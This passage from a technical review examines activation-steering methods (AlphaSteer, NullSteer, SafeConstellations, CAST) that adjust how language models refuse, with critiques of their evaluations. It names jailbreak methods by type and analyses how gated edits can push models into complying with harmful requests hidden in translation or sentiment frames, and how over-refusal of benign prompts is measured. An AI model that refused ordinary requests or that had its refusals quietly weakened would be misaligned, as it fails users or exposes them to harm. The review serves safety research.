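| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 96 | 95 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | MATH | 44 | 43 | 43 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | GSM8K | 79 | 79 | 78 |

The largest drop, for Qwen on GSM8K, is from 95 to 91, and with 100 questions even that may be noise. The edit evidently did not affect unfamiliar mathematics problems the way the edit in the example affects the arithmetic question. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the coverage of 0.92, which they consider high.

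We can't judge the mathematics prompts' coverage of 0.92 without knowing the coverage of harmful prompts, which the paper doesn't report. A random vector would have a coverage of about 1,638 / 4,096 = 0.40, so 0.92 is far above chance. But harmful prompts are also written in ordinary language and share the same chat template, so their coverage is probably high too. If it were 0.90, they would have 32% of their length outside the subspace, hardly more than the 28% of the mathematics prompts. The edit would then work only if the uncovered parts of the two kinds of prompts pointed in different directions.

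The plots of the added vector's length are the closest substitute for this baseline. Sheng and colleagues found that the vector was much shorter for benign prompts than for malicious ones, so the uncovered parts of familiar benign prompts must mostly point away from w. An engineer could compute w·h directly for a new kind of prompt, which is more informative than coverage and needs only a few examples. Coverage is still useful as a warning about prompts nobody has collected yet, because it doesn't depend on which malicious prompts went into the fit.

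### How many benign prompts are enough

Cutting the benign sample from 14,000 to 3,000 prompts lowered the Llama model's average utility from 67.3 to 52.9. The share of safe XSTest prompts that it answered, which resemble harmful ones, fell from 91.2% to 58%, while its GSM8K score fell only from 84 to 78. Coverage of the benign test prompts also fell, but the model refused jailbreaks at least as well as before.

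Sheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 prompts, and utility fell further. A sample of that size has at most 1,000 eigenvalues above zero. If they kept the cut-off at 60%, the method had to protect 1,638 directions, and at least 638 of those were arbitrary.

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, report a very different requirement for the number of benign hidden states. Their method, NullSteer, uses the same projection in models that accept images as well as text. They varied the number of benign hidden states used to compute the projection in MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-v1.5. Utility on two image question-answering benchmarks rose at first and levelled off at about eight hidden states.

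Eight hidden states span at most eight directions, so they cannot describe benign behaviour in general. A likelier explanation is that this edit would do little harm even with a poor projection. The malicious inputs were mostly photographs with small pixel changes designed to make the model comply. Such changes may leave a trace that ordinary images lack, and a probe for that trace would score low on benign inputs anyway. A decline would also have been hard to detect on the benchmarks. MiniGPT-4 scored 35.90 on one of them without the edit and 36.25 with it.

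NullSteer's objective also differs from AlphaSteer's, which makes the two harder to compare. It adds a term for the directions in which hidden states change when Zhu and colleagues mask the most influential parts of an adversarial image. They describe this term as suppressing those directions, but as printed, it pulls the edit towards them. The projection still leaves benign prompts in the sample unaffected.

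The number of prompts an engineer needs therefore depends on how similar the harmful and benign prompts are. AlphaSteer must distinguish "How can I kill a Python process?" from harmful requests that share most of its words, and even 3,000 benign prompts were too few for this.

### An independent test

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AlphaSteer and tested it on prompts chosen to be difficult. For each model, they started with 50 harmful prompts that the unedited model had answered. A language model then wrote 29 neighbours for each prompt: 19 harmful variants (such as paraphrases and translations), 5 benign prompts with the same structure, and 5 benign prompts that reuse the harmful words. A classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives percentages before and after the edit.

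| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Benign neighbours answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 92.5 | 98.6 → 94.2 | 66.5 → 61.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 → 73.2 | 99.2 → 95.8 | 62.0 → 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 → 87.7 | 97.1 → 73.8 | 68.3 → 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 → 65.8 | 98.8 → 94.8 | 58.4 → 48.2 |

These side effects are much larger than those in the original paper. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.5 to 10.3 points. The share of benign neighbours that the models answered fell by only about four points in three models, but it fell from 97.1% to 73.8% in the Llama model. When Canesse and colleagues had a different language model write the neighbours, the figure for Llama was 73.2%, so the drop does not depend on one set of wordings.

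The edit still did less damage than adding a constant refusal vector, which lowered MMLU scores by 6 to 22 points and left Llama answering only 47.8% of its benign neighbours. That vector came from a different procedure, though, so this comparison is less direct than the one by Sheng and colleagues.

Llama's unnecessary refusals were mainly of benign prompts that shared a harmful prompt's structure, with few among those that only reused its words. Some of the harmful prompts were multiple-choice questions, and the benign prompts with the same structure kept that format. If the benign sample contained few such questions, the format would lie partly outside the protected directions, and the probe could learn to associate it with harm. The edit would then push harmless multiple-choice questions too, as it did the arithmetic question in the example.

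This would also explain why scores fell on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, but it doesn't fit the results for Llama, which refused by far the most prompts with a shared structure and yet had the smallest loss on MMLU. Canesse and colleagues did not test the effect of the format separately.

Differences in setup may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The benign sample in the new test combined Alpaca and Coconot but had no separate mathematics set, and the malicious prompts came from the researchers' own benchmark. The researchers also left out the fixed tokens that open the model's reply when they recorded hidden states, and the choice of last token can change what a probe measures.

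Canesse and colleagues repeated the test of neighbouring prompts on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters in total. The share of benign neighbours that it answered fell from 98.6% to 74.8%. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the problem doesn't disappear with size.

### Harmful prompts that the edit misses

The probe's training also limits which harmful prompts it can detect. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted AlphaSteer to a Mistral-7B model with prompts from one jailbreak method, GCG, which appends a string of tokens found by optimisation. On a scale where lower scores mean a stronger defence, the model scored 8.8 against GCG and between 18.8 and 41.3 against five other methods. Adding examples of one of these, AutoDAN, to the training data lowered the AutoDAN score from 35.8 to 1.9 but hardly changed the scores for the four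 methods still missing from the data.

Chen and colleagues don't give scores for the unedited model alongside these, so it is unclear how much the edit protected against unfamiliar methods. Sheng and colleagues obtained high refusal rates on methods absent from their training prompts, probably because their 2,000 malicious prompts were more varied.

Even so, different jailbreaks needed very different values of α. The Llama model refused 99% of prompts from the AdvPrompter method at α = 0.1. For a variant of FlipAttack, which scrambles the text of the request, it refused 2% at 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. The probe may have given the FlipAttack prompts low scores. Raising α to compensate multiplies the push on every benign prompt with a non-zero score by the same factor.

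A more flexible edit might separate harmful and benign prompts better than a linear one, but it can lose the linear edit's protection of benign prompts. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the linear regression with a small neural network, refusals of jailbreaks rose slightly, to 93%, but average utility fell from 67.3 to 56.1. They suspect overfitting. Another possible reason is that a neural network may turn a small leftover component into a large push, whereas a linear map keeps the push proportional to the component.

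Chen and colleagues also use a neural network, but they replace the projection with a penalty in the training objective. The penalty is the mean squared length of the edit at benign hidden states, and it has a very large weight. Dropping the projection helps if benign hidden states lie near a curved surface. A linear map must ignore every direction the surface spans, while a nonlinear edit can be close to zero on the surface and still depend on those directions elsewhere. However, the penalty makes the edit small only on average over the training sample, so the edit could still be large for a rare kind of benign prompt, even one in the sample.

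## Edits that depend on the task

AlphaSteer makes a model refuse more harmful prompts while leaving benign ones mostly alone. Over-refused prompts are themselves benign, so an edit that is zero on every benign hidden state cannot correct over-refusal. An engineer could protect only the prompts that the model answers, but over-refused prompts lie inside the clusters of their tasks, so most of each over-refused prompt's hidden state would still lie in the protected subspace.

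SafeConstellations, a method that Maskey and colleagues published in July 2026, compares each prompt with a set of known tasks and edits the hidden state only if the best match is on a list of benign tasks.

### How SafeConstellations works

Maskey and colleagues first run the model on training prompts for each task, and GPT-4o judges whether it answered or refused. For every task and layer, they compute the centroid a of the answered prompts and the centroid r of the over-refused ones. The steering vector is v = a − r. They rank the layers by

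‖v‖ / (σₐ + σᵣ)

where σₐ and σᵣ measure the spread of the two groups, and store the centroids and vectors of the five best layers per task. For translation in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are layers 14, 15, 18 and 20 and the final one.

Both centroids come from the same task, so v leaves out the gap between tasks that a pooled difference in means can contain. But v may still contain a difference between the texts, because the refused texts are probably more alarming on average. Adding v could then make later layers represent a text as less harmful, as well as making a refusal less likely.

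A new prompt goes through four steps:

1. The model processes the prompt, and the method compares the last token's hidden state h with the stored centroids. The best match is the predicted task.
2. If the match score is below 0.85, or the task is not on the benign list, the model answers without an edit. The list contains sentiment analysis, translation, decryption and answering from a passage. Rephrasing is in the store but not on the list.
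3. Otherwise, the method ranks the layers by ‖h − a‖ / ‖h − r‖ and selects the four with the highest values, where h is closest to the refused centroid relative to the answered one.
4. At each selected layer, it replaces h with h + λv/‖v‖.

The strength λ grows as h gets closer to the refused centroid, but the published settings keep it below 0.36. How large a shift that is depends on the length of the hidden states, which Maskey and colleagues don't report.

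The third step may matter little, because choosing four of the five stored layers drops only one. In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, Maskey and colleagues printed the inverse of this ratio, which would select the layers where the prompt already looks most like an answered one. Both versions report the same results, so it is unclear which rule produced them.

### Whether the match score can reach 0.85

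In the published version, the match score for a task is the average over its stored layers of

cos(h, a) − cos(h, r)

This difference lies between −2 and 2, so 0.85 is possible in principle. But the two centroids limit how large it can get. If â and r̂ are the centroids scaled to length 1, the difference can't exceed

‖â − r̂‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(a, r))

For the score to reach 0.85, the cosine between the centroids must be 0.64 or less, an angle of at least 50°. Answered and refused prompts from one task are probably much closer together than that. With a cosine of 0.95 between the centroids, the score could never exceed 0.32. A prompt that the model is about to refuse should also be closer to r than to a, which makes its score negative, so the gate would stay closed for the prompts that need correcting.

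The appendix gives no rescaling that would solve this. Maskey and colleagues write only that they chose 0.85 empirically, after also trying 0.5, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9. Elsewhere they rescale the difference to between 0 and 1, by adding 2 and dividing by 4, but they use the result to set λ. Applying the gate's 0.85 threshold to that result would raise the required difference to 1.4.

The first version has a simpler score, the average of cos(h, a) alone, for which 0.85 is a natural threshold. Both versions report the same threshold and results, so the experiments probably used the simpler score.

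A cosine of 0.85 is still a loose requirement, because the centroid's direction then accounts for only 0.85² ≈ 72% of the hidden state's squared length. The other 28% can hold anything else, including whatever marks a request as harmful. A component that all prompts share makes the gate even looser. The table gives the simple score for the four-dimensional example, where the translation centroid is (4, 0, 0, 0), and for a version with 5 added to the fourth coordinate of every vector.

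| Prompt | Cosine with the translation centroid | With the shared offset |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, first | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment, first | −0.97 | 0.22 |
| Harmful request | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Arithmetic question | 0.60 | 0.94 |

At a threshold of 0.85, only the translation prompts pass without the offset, but adding it lets the harmful request and the arithmetic question pass too. Real prompts end in the same template tokens, so their hidden states probably share a large component. Subtracting the overall mean before computing the cosines would remove that component, but neither version of the paper mentions doing so.

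### Results on the test prompts

Of the 1,047 prompts, 276 are for translation, 252 for sentiment analysis, 246 for decryption, 243 for rephrasing and 30 for answering questions from a passage. Maskey and colleagues trained on about three quarters and tested on 270. The counts for the edited models below follow from the published percentages.

| Model and edit | Over-refusals | Share of 270 | Reduction | MMLU accuracy |
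|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, unedited | 48 | 17.77% | – | 46.57% |
| Full method | 13 | 4.81% | 72.9% | 46.57% |
| Final layer only | 16 | 5.92% | 66.7% | 46.57% |
| Late layers only | 17 | 6.29% | 64.6% | 46.57% |
| Without the adaptive strength | 18 | 6.64% | 62.5% | 46.57% |
| Not task-specific, intense | 19 | 7.03% | 60.4% | 43.66% |
| Not task-specific, four fixed layers | 45 | 16.66% | 6.3% | 39.20% |
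| Qwen1.5-7B, unedited | 22 | 8.15% | – | 28.42% |
| Full method | 8 | 2.96% | 63.6% | 28.42% |

The percentages are shares of all test prompts, including the rephrasing prompts, which by definition can't count as over-refusals. The unedited rates would therefore be higher among benign prompts alone.

The full method fixed 35 of LLaMA's 48 over-refusals, which is well beyond chance. The gaps between its variants are only three to five prompts, too few to show that choosing layers for each prompt helps. Maskey and colleagues credit the adaptive strength with a further 2.08% reduction, or one prompt out of 48. The intense edit that ignored the task fixed nearly as many over-refusals, but it sometimes produced garbled translations or repeated a single token. The judge still classed such outputs as direct answers.

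Two details make the headline figure less certain. First, the paper reports that the best configuration edited 85.4% of samples and that 73.2% of those became answers. If the samples are the 48 over-refusals, 41 were edited and 30 became answers, which would leave 18 refusals instead of 13. Second, the appendix lists 28 over-refused translation prompts and 20 over-refused sentiment prompts used for the stored vectors, also 48 in total, but a training set three times as large as the test set should contain about 140 such prompts. The match may be a coincidence, but if these are the same prompts, the test partly measures how well the edit fits its own training data.

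The improvement also varied by task. Over-refusal in LLaMA fell from 46.7% to 8.9% on translation, but only from 36.4% to 18.2% on sentiment analysis. In Qwen, it fell from 63.3% to 43.3% on decryption.

The MMLU scores are weak evidence about the side effects of the edit itself. LLaMA's accuracy is identical to two decimal places in every task-specific configuration, most likely because the gate never opened on a multiple-choice question. Qwen's score of 28.42% was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall. Correct refusal is the behaviour most at risk, but the results don't include its rate after the edit.

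### One global direction against task-specific ones

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey and colleagues measured correct refusals. Using LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared the task-conditioned edit from SafeConstellations with removing one global direction, the difference in means between refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones.

| | Unedited | Global direction removed | Task-conditioned edit |
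|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal rate | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Correct refusal rate | 65% | 20% | 30% |

The global edit reduced over-refusal by 30 percentage points and correct refusal by 45, a ratio of 0.67. The task-conditioned edit reduced them by 55 and 35 points, a ratio of 1.57. The task-conditioned edit is clearly better by this measure, but it still cut the share of harmful prompts the model refused from about two thirds to less than a third.

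The paper doesn't state the group size for this test, but all of these rates are multiples of 5, which would fit groups of 20 prompts. With groups of that size, the two edits would differ by five prompts on over-refusal and by only two on correct refusal. Maskey and colleagues also report a single run, so the advantage on correct refusal could easily be noise.

They read the comparison as evidence that over-refusal has its own geometry, with a direction that varies by task. The result fits this view, but the edits differ in other ways. One removes a direction computed from harmful requests, while the other adds vectors computed from over-refused prompts, at selected layers and only when the gate opens. A fairer test would pool the over-refused prompts from all tasks into one vector and apply it with the same gate, layers and strength. If the task-specific vectors still did better, the variation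 in direction between tasks would be the most likely reason.

The advantage may also be smaller in other models. The single best direction captured only 47% of the set of over-refusal directions in LLaMA, compared with 75% in Qwen2.5-7B and 67% in Gemma-3-4B. One shared vector might be almost good enough in Qwen and Gemma, but Maskey and colleagues did not run the comparison on those models.

The gate for benign tasks may have let through so many harmful prompts because many were framed as translation or sentiment tasks, which the gate is supposed to open for. The paper's list of correct refusals includes 34 in translation frames and 32 in sentiment frames, out of 104 (although the paper gives the total as 75). If the test prompts had a similar mix, about 63% of the correct refusals were exposed to the edit, which is close to the 54% that disappeared.

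### When the gate is wrong

The gate depends only on the task, but the right response can also depend on the text. Of the 1,047 prompts, 82 put a jailbreak into a sentiment or translation frame. The model should refuse these, but Maskey and colleagues' formula counts every refusal in a benign frame as an over-refusal. The edit therefore pushes the model towards answering these prompts, and the metric counts the drop in refusals as an improvement.

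How much harm this does depends on the task. A sentiment label reveals almost nothing about how to carry out a dangerous request, but a translation restates the whole text in another language. In the later paper, Maskey and colleagues accept that refusing is defensible when the output can restate harmful content, so they treat tasks such as drafting a message differently. But they group translation with the tasks whose output is a bounded analysis. They recommend using such edits only in contexts a developer has defined as benign, and testing the edits with adversarial prompts first.

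Their extended set of twelve frames gives an idea of what a gate that ignores the text would expose in each.

| Task frame | Over-refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword identification | 155 | 61 |
| Translation | 18 | 10 |
| Sentiment analysis | 13 | 7 |
| Conversational reply | 17 | 63 |
| Message drafting | 12 | 59 |
| Continuing a text | 11 | 56 |

In the first three frames, most refusals are errors, so an edit might be worthwhile if the harmful cases are mild. In the last three, the gate would put four or five correct refusals at risk for every over-refusal it could fix.

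A wrong task label matters most when one of the two confused tasks is on the benign list and the other is not. If the gate mistakes a sentiment prompt for a translation prompt, both on the list, it adds the wrong vector, which may fail to prevent the refusal but should not make the model start translating. Mistaking a rephrasing prompt for a translation prompt is worse, because rephrasing is left off the list to protect correct refusals. Maskey and colleagues don't report how often the gate picks the wrong task. Errors were probably rare in their test, where the training and test prompts used the same instruction templates, but they may be more common when users choose their own wording.

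Some prompts combine tasks, such as "Translate this review into French and say whether it is positive." If the hidden state falls halfway between two centroids, neither cosine may reach 0.85, and the model behaves as it would without the edit. But the last token's hidden state might mostly reflect one of the instructions. A request to translate a text and then write a more persuasive version could be treated as a plain translation, and the edit would also affect the persuasive version.

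For a task missing from the store, the gate should stay closed and leave the over-refusals in place. Keyword identification was not among the original five tasks, and the model refused 24% of the benign prompts for that task. The developer can add a new task, and Maskey and colleagues write that four to eight examples of each kind are enough.

That number looks optimistic. In layers 12 to 20 of LLaMA, the silhouette score between answered and over-refused translation prompts was about 0.14, measured with cosine distance. For two spherical clouds of unit-length hidden states, this puts the true centroids about 0.57s apart, where s is the typical distance from a prompt to its centroid. With n prompts in each group, the sampling error in v has a length of about s√(2/n):

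- 4 prompts each: an error of 0.71s, which is larger than the true difference
- 8 prompts each: an error of 0.50s, almost as large
- 25 prompts each: an error of 0.28s, about half as large

The estimated vector would have a cosine of only about 0.63 with the true vector in the first case, 0.75 in the second and 0.90 in the third. These figures are rough because real clouds are not spherical, but a vector estimated from four examples probably consists largely of the peculiarities of those examples.

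### CAST and the mathematics tests

Conditional activation steering (CAST) compares a prompt's hidden state with a stored condition vector, such as one for harmful requests, and adds a refusal vector only if the match passes a threshold. Such a gate can fail badly on a subject that its designers did not plan for. In Sheng and colleagues' tests of AlphaSteer, CAST scored 0% on both mathematics sets, MATH and GSM8K.

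Sheng and colleagues attribute the zeros to the gate misclassifying mathematics problems as harmful prompts. This probably happened almost every time. The models got at least 79% of the GSM8K questions right without an edit, so they would very likely have answered some of the 100 correctly if the gate had classified more than about four as harmless.

A condition vector captures only one direction of the hidden state, so mathematics problems can fall close to harmful requests along it even though the two look nothing alike to a human reader. If the vector comes from a contrast between harmful requests and everyday instructions, that contrast doesn't determine where mathematics problems will fall. The same is true of the arithmetic question in the four-dimensional example. Running the gate on a few dozen mathematics prompts would have revealed the error before any test of accuracy.

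CAST and SafeConstellations also fail in opposite directions when their gates open by mistake. With CAST, the model refuses a harmless question and the user notices. With SafeConstellations, the model may comply with a harmful request, and an over-refusal benchmark will record an improvement.

### A gate or a null-space constraint

A closed gate leaves the model unchanged, whereas AlphaSteer makes small edits on most benign prompts. These edits were enough to lower MMLU accuracy in the independent test by Canesse and colleagues.

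CAST applies a full-strength edit once its gate opens, even if the prompt has only just passed the threshold, whereas a small mismatch with AlphaSteer's benign sample causes only a small edit. This probably explains much of the difference on mathematics, where AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the models' accuracy even without mathematics data in its benign sample, while CAST lost all of it.

The null-space constraint therefore seems the safer choice for a model that refuses too few harmful requests, provided that the benign sample is large and varied. It can't correct over-refusal alone, because the prompts that need correcting are among those it protects. A gate is reasonable for over-refusal if an application uses a few fixed templates and the developer can check them all, but much less so in an open chat.

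The two could also work together. Once a gate has recognised a translation prompt, the engineer could replace the fixed shift with an edit of the form

h′ = h + α(w·h)v

and choose w to be perpendicular to the hidden states of translation prompts that the model refuses correctly. The protected sample would then contain harmful prompts instead of benign ones. With 34 such prompts, this takes up at most 34 of LLaMA's 4,096 directions, so there would be plenty of room for w. Whether it would also protect harmful translation prompts outside the sample is uncertain, as 34 examples are very few, and neither Maskey's group nor Sheng and colleagues tested this combination.

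## How to test that unrelated behaviour has survived

Researchers who report that an edit leaves other behaviour intact may be referring to the hidden states, the output probabilities, benchmark scores, or the model's behaviour on untested prompts. Most steering studies report benchmark scores, although users mostly care about how the model behaves on untested prompts.

### What each kind of "intact" implies

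If an edit leaves the hidden states at every token position unchanged from the edited layer onwards, the outputs will also be unchanged, because everything the model computes afterwards depends only on those states. Checking only the last prompt token isn't enough. An edit might leave that token's hidden state unchanged at the edited layer but alter an earlier token's, and attention in later layers could then carry the change to the last token. An edit that leaves the prompt's hidden states unchanged but alters the tenth word of the answer can also change every word after it.

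Different hidden states can produce the same probabilities. For example, many models divide the final hidden state by its overall size before computing the scores, so doubling that state barely changes the probabilities.

If an edit leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, its answers also stay the same, provided it always picks the most likely token. If it samples at random, answers vary between runs even without an edit, and only the expected score stays the same.

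An equal score is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and an edit makes three of those answers wrong but corrects three of the other five. The score is still 95, although six answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found this pattern in compressed models, which store their weights with less precision to save memory. Six compression schemes hardly affected accuracy on seven tasks, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Steering may cause fewer or more flips, but they can also cancel out in the score.

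That count also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compression in a small model that chooses between options, counts a flip whenever the model's top choice changes. It also measures a noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders and counting the flips. A steering study could measure its noise floor the same way, using its unedited model.

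The size of a change in probabilities also doesn't determine whether the answer changes. A common measure of that size is the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is an option's probability before the edit and q its probability afterwards. If an edit moves the right answer of a two-option question from 0.55 to 0.45, the divergence is only 0.02, but the answer flips. If the edit moves it from 0.99 to 0.80, the divergence is 0.18, but the answer stays the same. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that proposed reporting both divergence and answer flips for compressed models. Reporting both would be useful for steering too, since a large divergence without flips may mean that a slightly stronger edit would start to change answers.

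### How large a fall a test can detect

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, and we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

When Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer without mathematics data, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 95 to 91 on 100 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 11. Even if both scores had been 95, the interval would have extended to a loss of 6 points.

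A fall in performance that isn't statistically significant is poor evidence that nothing was lost. A better test sets an acceptable loss beforehand and counts the behaviour as intact only if the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model.

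Both models usually answer the same questions, so a researcher can compare them question by question. Let q be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and δ the fall in accuracy. To detect the fall with 80% power (that is, in four out of five such experiments) at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

n = 7.85 (q − δ²) / δ²

questions. The table applies this to a fall from 95% to 94%.

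| Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 780 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,350 |
| 3% | 2% | 3,920 |
| 5.7% | 4.7% | 8,150 |

The last row is what we would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated, and it gives the same number as an unpaired test. A mild edit should be much closer to the top of the table. For Qwen, the standard error is smallest, at 2.0 points, if only four answers changed, all from right to wrong. But four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight, so a fall of four points on 100 questions is weak evidence however the answers are paired.

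These numbers are valid only if the questions are independent, and task prompts often aren't. Miller's example is MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the similarity between versions of the same problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions were worth only about 700 independent ones. A researcher who put each of 100 texts into 20 frames and counted 2,000 independent prompts would underestimate the error in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to estimate the error.

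Randomness in the model's answers also adds noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question can therefore reveal differences several times smaller than one answer per question would. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature setting to reduce this randomness, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested.

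### Benchmarks on which the gate stays closed

More questions don't help if the edit never acts on them. For an edit with a gate, let g be the share of benchmark questions on which the gate opens, and D the average change in score on those questions. Then

change in benchmark score = g × D

If g is zero, the score can't change, even if the edit would ruin every answer it was applied to. This is probably why LLaMA's MMLU score stayed at 46.57% in every task-specific configuration of SafeConstellations, while edits applied regardless of task lowered it.

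The identical scores suggest that the method doesn't affect answers to multiple-choice questions. But they don't measure its effect on translation or sentiment analysis, where the gate is supposed to open. The edit could make a translation clumsier or less accurate, even for prompts that the model already answered. Maskey and colleagues used only a subset of MMLU and acknowledge that it doesn't measure factuality, coherence, calibration or performance on long inputs.

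A small g is almost as uninformative. If the gate opens on 1% of questions (g = 0.01) and accuracy on those falls by 50 points (D = 50), the benchmark score drops by only half a point. Detecting that drop from a starting accuracy of 95% would take about 31,000 questions in an unpaired test. Reporting g for every benchmark, then forcing the gate open on a few hundred questions to estimate D, would take far less testing.

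### FaithSteer-BENCH

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test both whether steering works and whether it has side effects. They compare four ways of computing a constant steering vector, choosing each method's strength on separate calibration data and then keeping it fixed. A method has to meet three pass/fail criteria, which they call gates, though these don't switch the edit on or off.

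| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | The target answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, up by at least 0.15; accuracy on the target behaviour rises by at least 5 points; the variance measure is at most 0.020 |
| Utility | Average accuracy on four general benchmarks falls by at most 2 points |
| Robustness | Under the worst disturbance, the target answer keeps at least 80% of its probability |

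The disturbances include giving the model a role, relabelling the options from A and B to 1 and 2, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

For refusal, their summary covers two methods on four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses the average difference between paired hidden states, while inference-time intervention (ITI) uses the direction perpendicular to a linear probe's boundary. Both methods failed the control criterion on every model. CAA passed the utility criterion on all four models, and ITI passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness criterion.

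That pass probably doesn't reflect a robust edit. With Base64, the probability of the target answer was close to 0.5 for almost every combination, as it would be if the model were guessing between two options. Gemma passed because its probability started at only 0.58, so it kept 83% of that when it fell to 0.48. A method that met the control criterion exactly, at 0.70, would keep only 71% if the model guessed. So if a model can't read Base64, any method that meets the control criterion must fail the robustness criterion.

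The two-point allowance for utility also needs a large test. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, a two-point gap is often within sampling noise even on a few thousand questions. In the tables of Ding and colleagues, the unsteered Llama-2-13B scored between 44% and 47% on OpenBookQA, depending on which steering task it was the baseline for. Its average over all four benchmarks varied by less than a point.

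Ding and colleagues also look for an explanation of the side effects in the hidden states. For each capability question, they compute the gradient of the correct answer's lead over a wrong one. This is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would increase the lead fastest. Averaging these gradients gives a capability direction c, and the overlap score of a steering vector v is

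|cos(v, c)|

The idea is reasonable, because a small edit αv changes the lead by roughly α times the dot product of v and the gradient. But the absolute value removes the sign, so an edit that helps on average can score as high as one that hurts. Averaging makes the score zero if moving along v helps on half the questions and hurts equally on the other half, even though every question is affected. The cosine also ignores the length of the edit.

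They also measure consistency, the average cosine between each prompt's shift at a later layer and the mean shift. For refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the results were:

| | CAA | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the shift | 0.256 | 0.735 |
| Overlap score | 0.078 | 0.086 |
| Average capability | +1.5 points | −11.25 points |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | +1 point | −18 points |

ITI shifted the hidden states much more consistently, but the model lost a good deal of its general ability. Consistency only means that prompts move in the same direction, and other tasks may well depend on that direction.

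Ding and colleagues suggest that ITI's higher overlap with the capability direction accounts for the loss. Both overlaps are about five times what we would expect from random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so they may be real, but a difference of 0.008 seems far too small to explain a gap of nearly 13 points. The size of the edit could also explain the loss, since the strength setting was 20 for ITI and 1 for CAA, though the two vectors may differ in length too. Comparing the two methods at equal shift lengths would help separate these explanations.

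### Holding out whole tasks

Researchers can't directly measure behaviour on prompts that nobody thought to test, but they can simulate such prompts by building the edit without some of the available ones and then testing it on those. The choice of which prompts to leave out matters a great deal because prompts cluster by task.

The table illustrates this with the four-dimensional example, giving the edit's score for each omitted prompt. A score of 0 means no push, and 1 is the push that the harmful request receives.

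| Left out of the benign sample | Coverage of the omitted prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The second translation prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Both translation prompts | 0.94 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Both sentiment prompts | 0.94 | 0 |
| The arithmetic question (never in the sample) | 0.36 | 1.33 |

Leaving out a single translation prompt reveals no problem, because the remaining prompts still span its directions. A random split into training and test prompts has the same weakness, since nearly every test prompt has neighbours from its own task in the training set. Leaving out the whole task exposes the leak. AlphaSteer's test without mathematics data was a test of this kind for one subject, and a fuller version would repeat it for every task:

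1. Remove all prompts for one task, including close relatives. If translation into Spanish is held out, translation into Hindi should be too.
2. Build the edit from the remaining tasks, and choose its cut-offs, layers and strength without looking at the omitted one.
3. Run the edited and unedited models on the same prompts from the omitted task. Count changed answers as well as the change in score, and record how often the gate opens or how large the edit is.
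4. Repeat for each task, then report the average, the worst result and the coverage for every task.

Whatever the purpose of the edit, the tasks should include harmful requests that the model ought to refuse. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model for harmless aims can weaken its safety behaviour.

The worst result matters because an average can hide a large loss on one task. If an edit lowers the score on one of twelve tasks by 24 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the average falls by two points, which would just meet the utility criterion in FaithSteer-BENCH. In a more extreme case, Llama with the gated method CAST still answered 90% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 92.4% unedited, but got none of the mathematics questions right.

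When an edited model is tested on many tasks, the worst result will look bad even if the edit did no harm, because the scores are noisy. For example, if the model's true accuracy is 95% on each of 20 tasks both before and after the edit, and each task has 100 questions, the largest apparent fall between two independent runs will average nearly 6 percentage points. A researcher should therefore retest the worst task on new prompts before concluding that the edit damaged it.

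Reporting coverage for each task shows whether low coverage reliably predicts damage. In the example, the omitted translation and sentiment prompts have the same coverage but only the translation prompts are pushed, which is a reason not to rely on coverage alone.

The number of tasks also limits what the test can show about other tasks. If an edit damages none of twelve held-out tasks, it could still damage up to 22% of all tasks, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 tasks with no damage. Both figures assume that the tasks are a random sample of what users ask for, but researchers usually choose tasks that are easy to collect and score.
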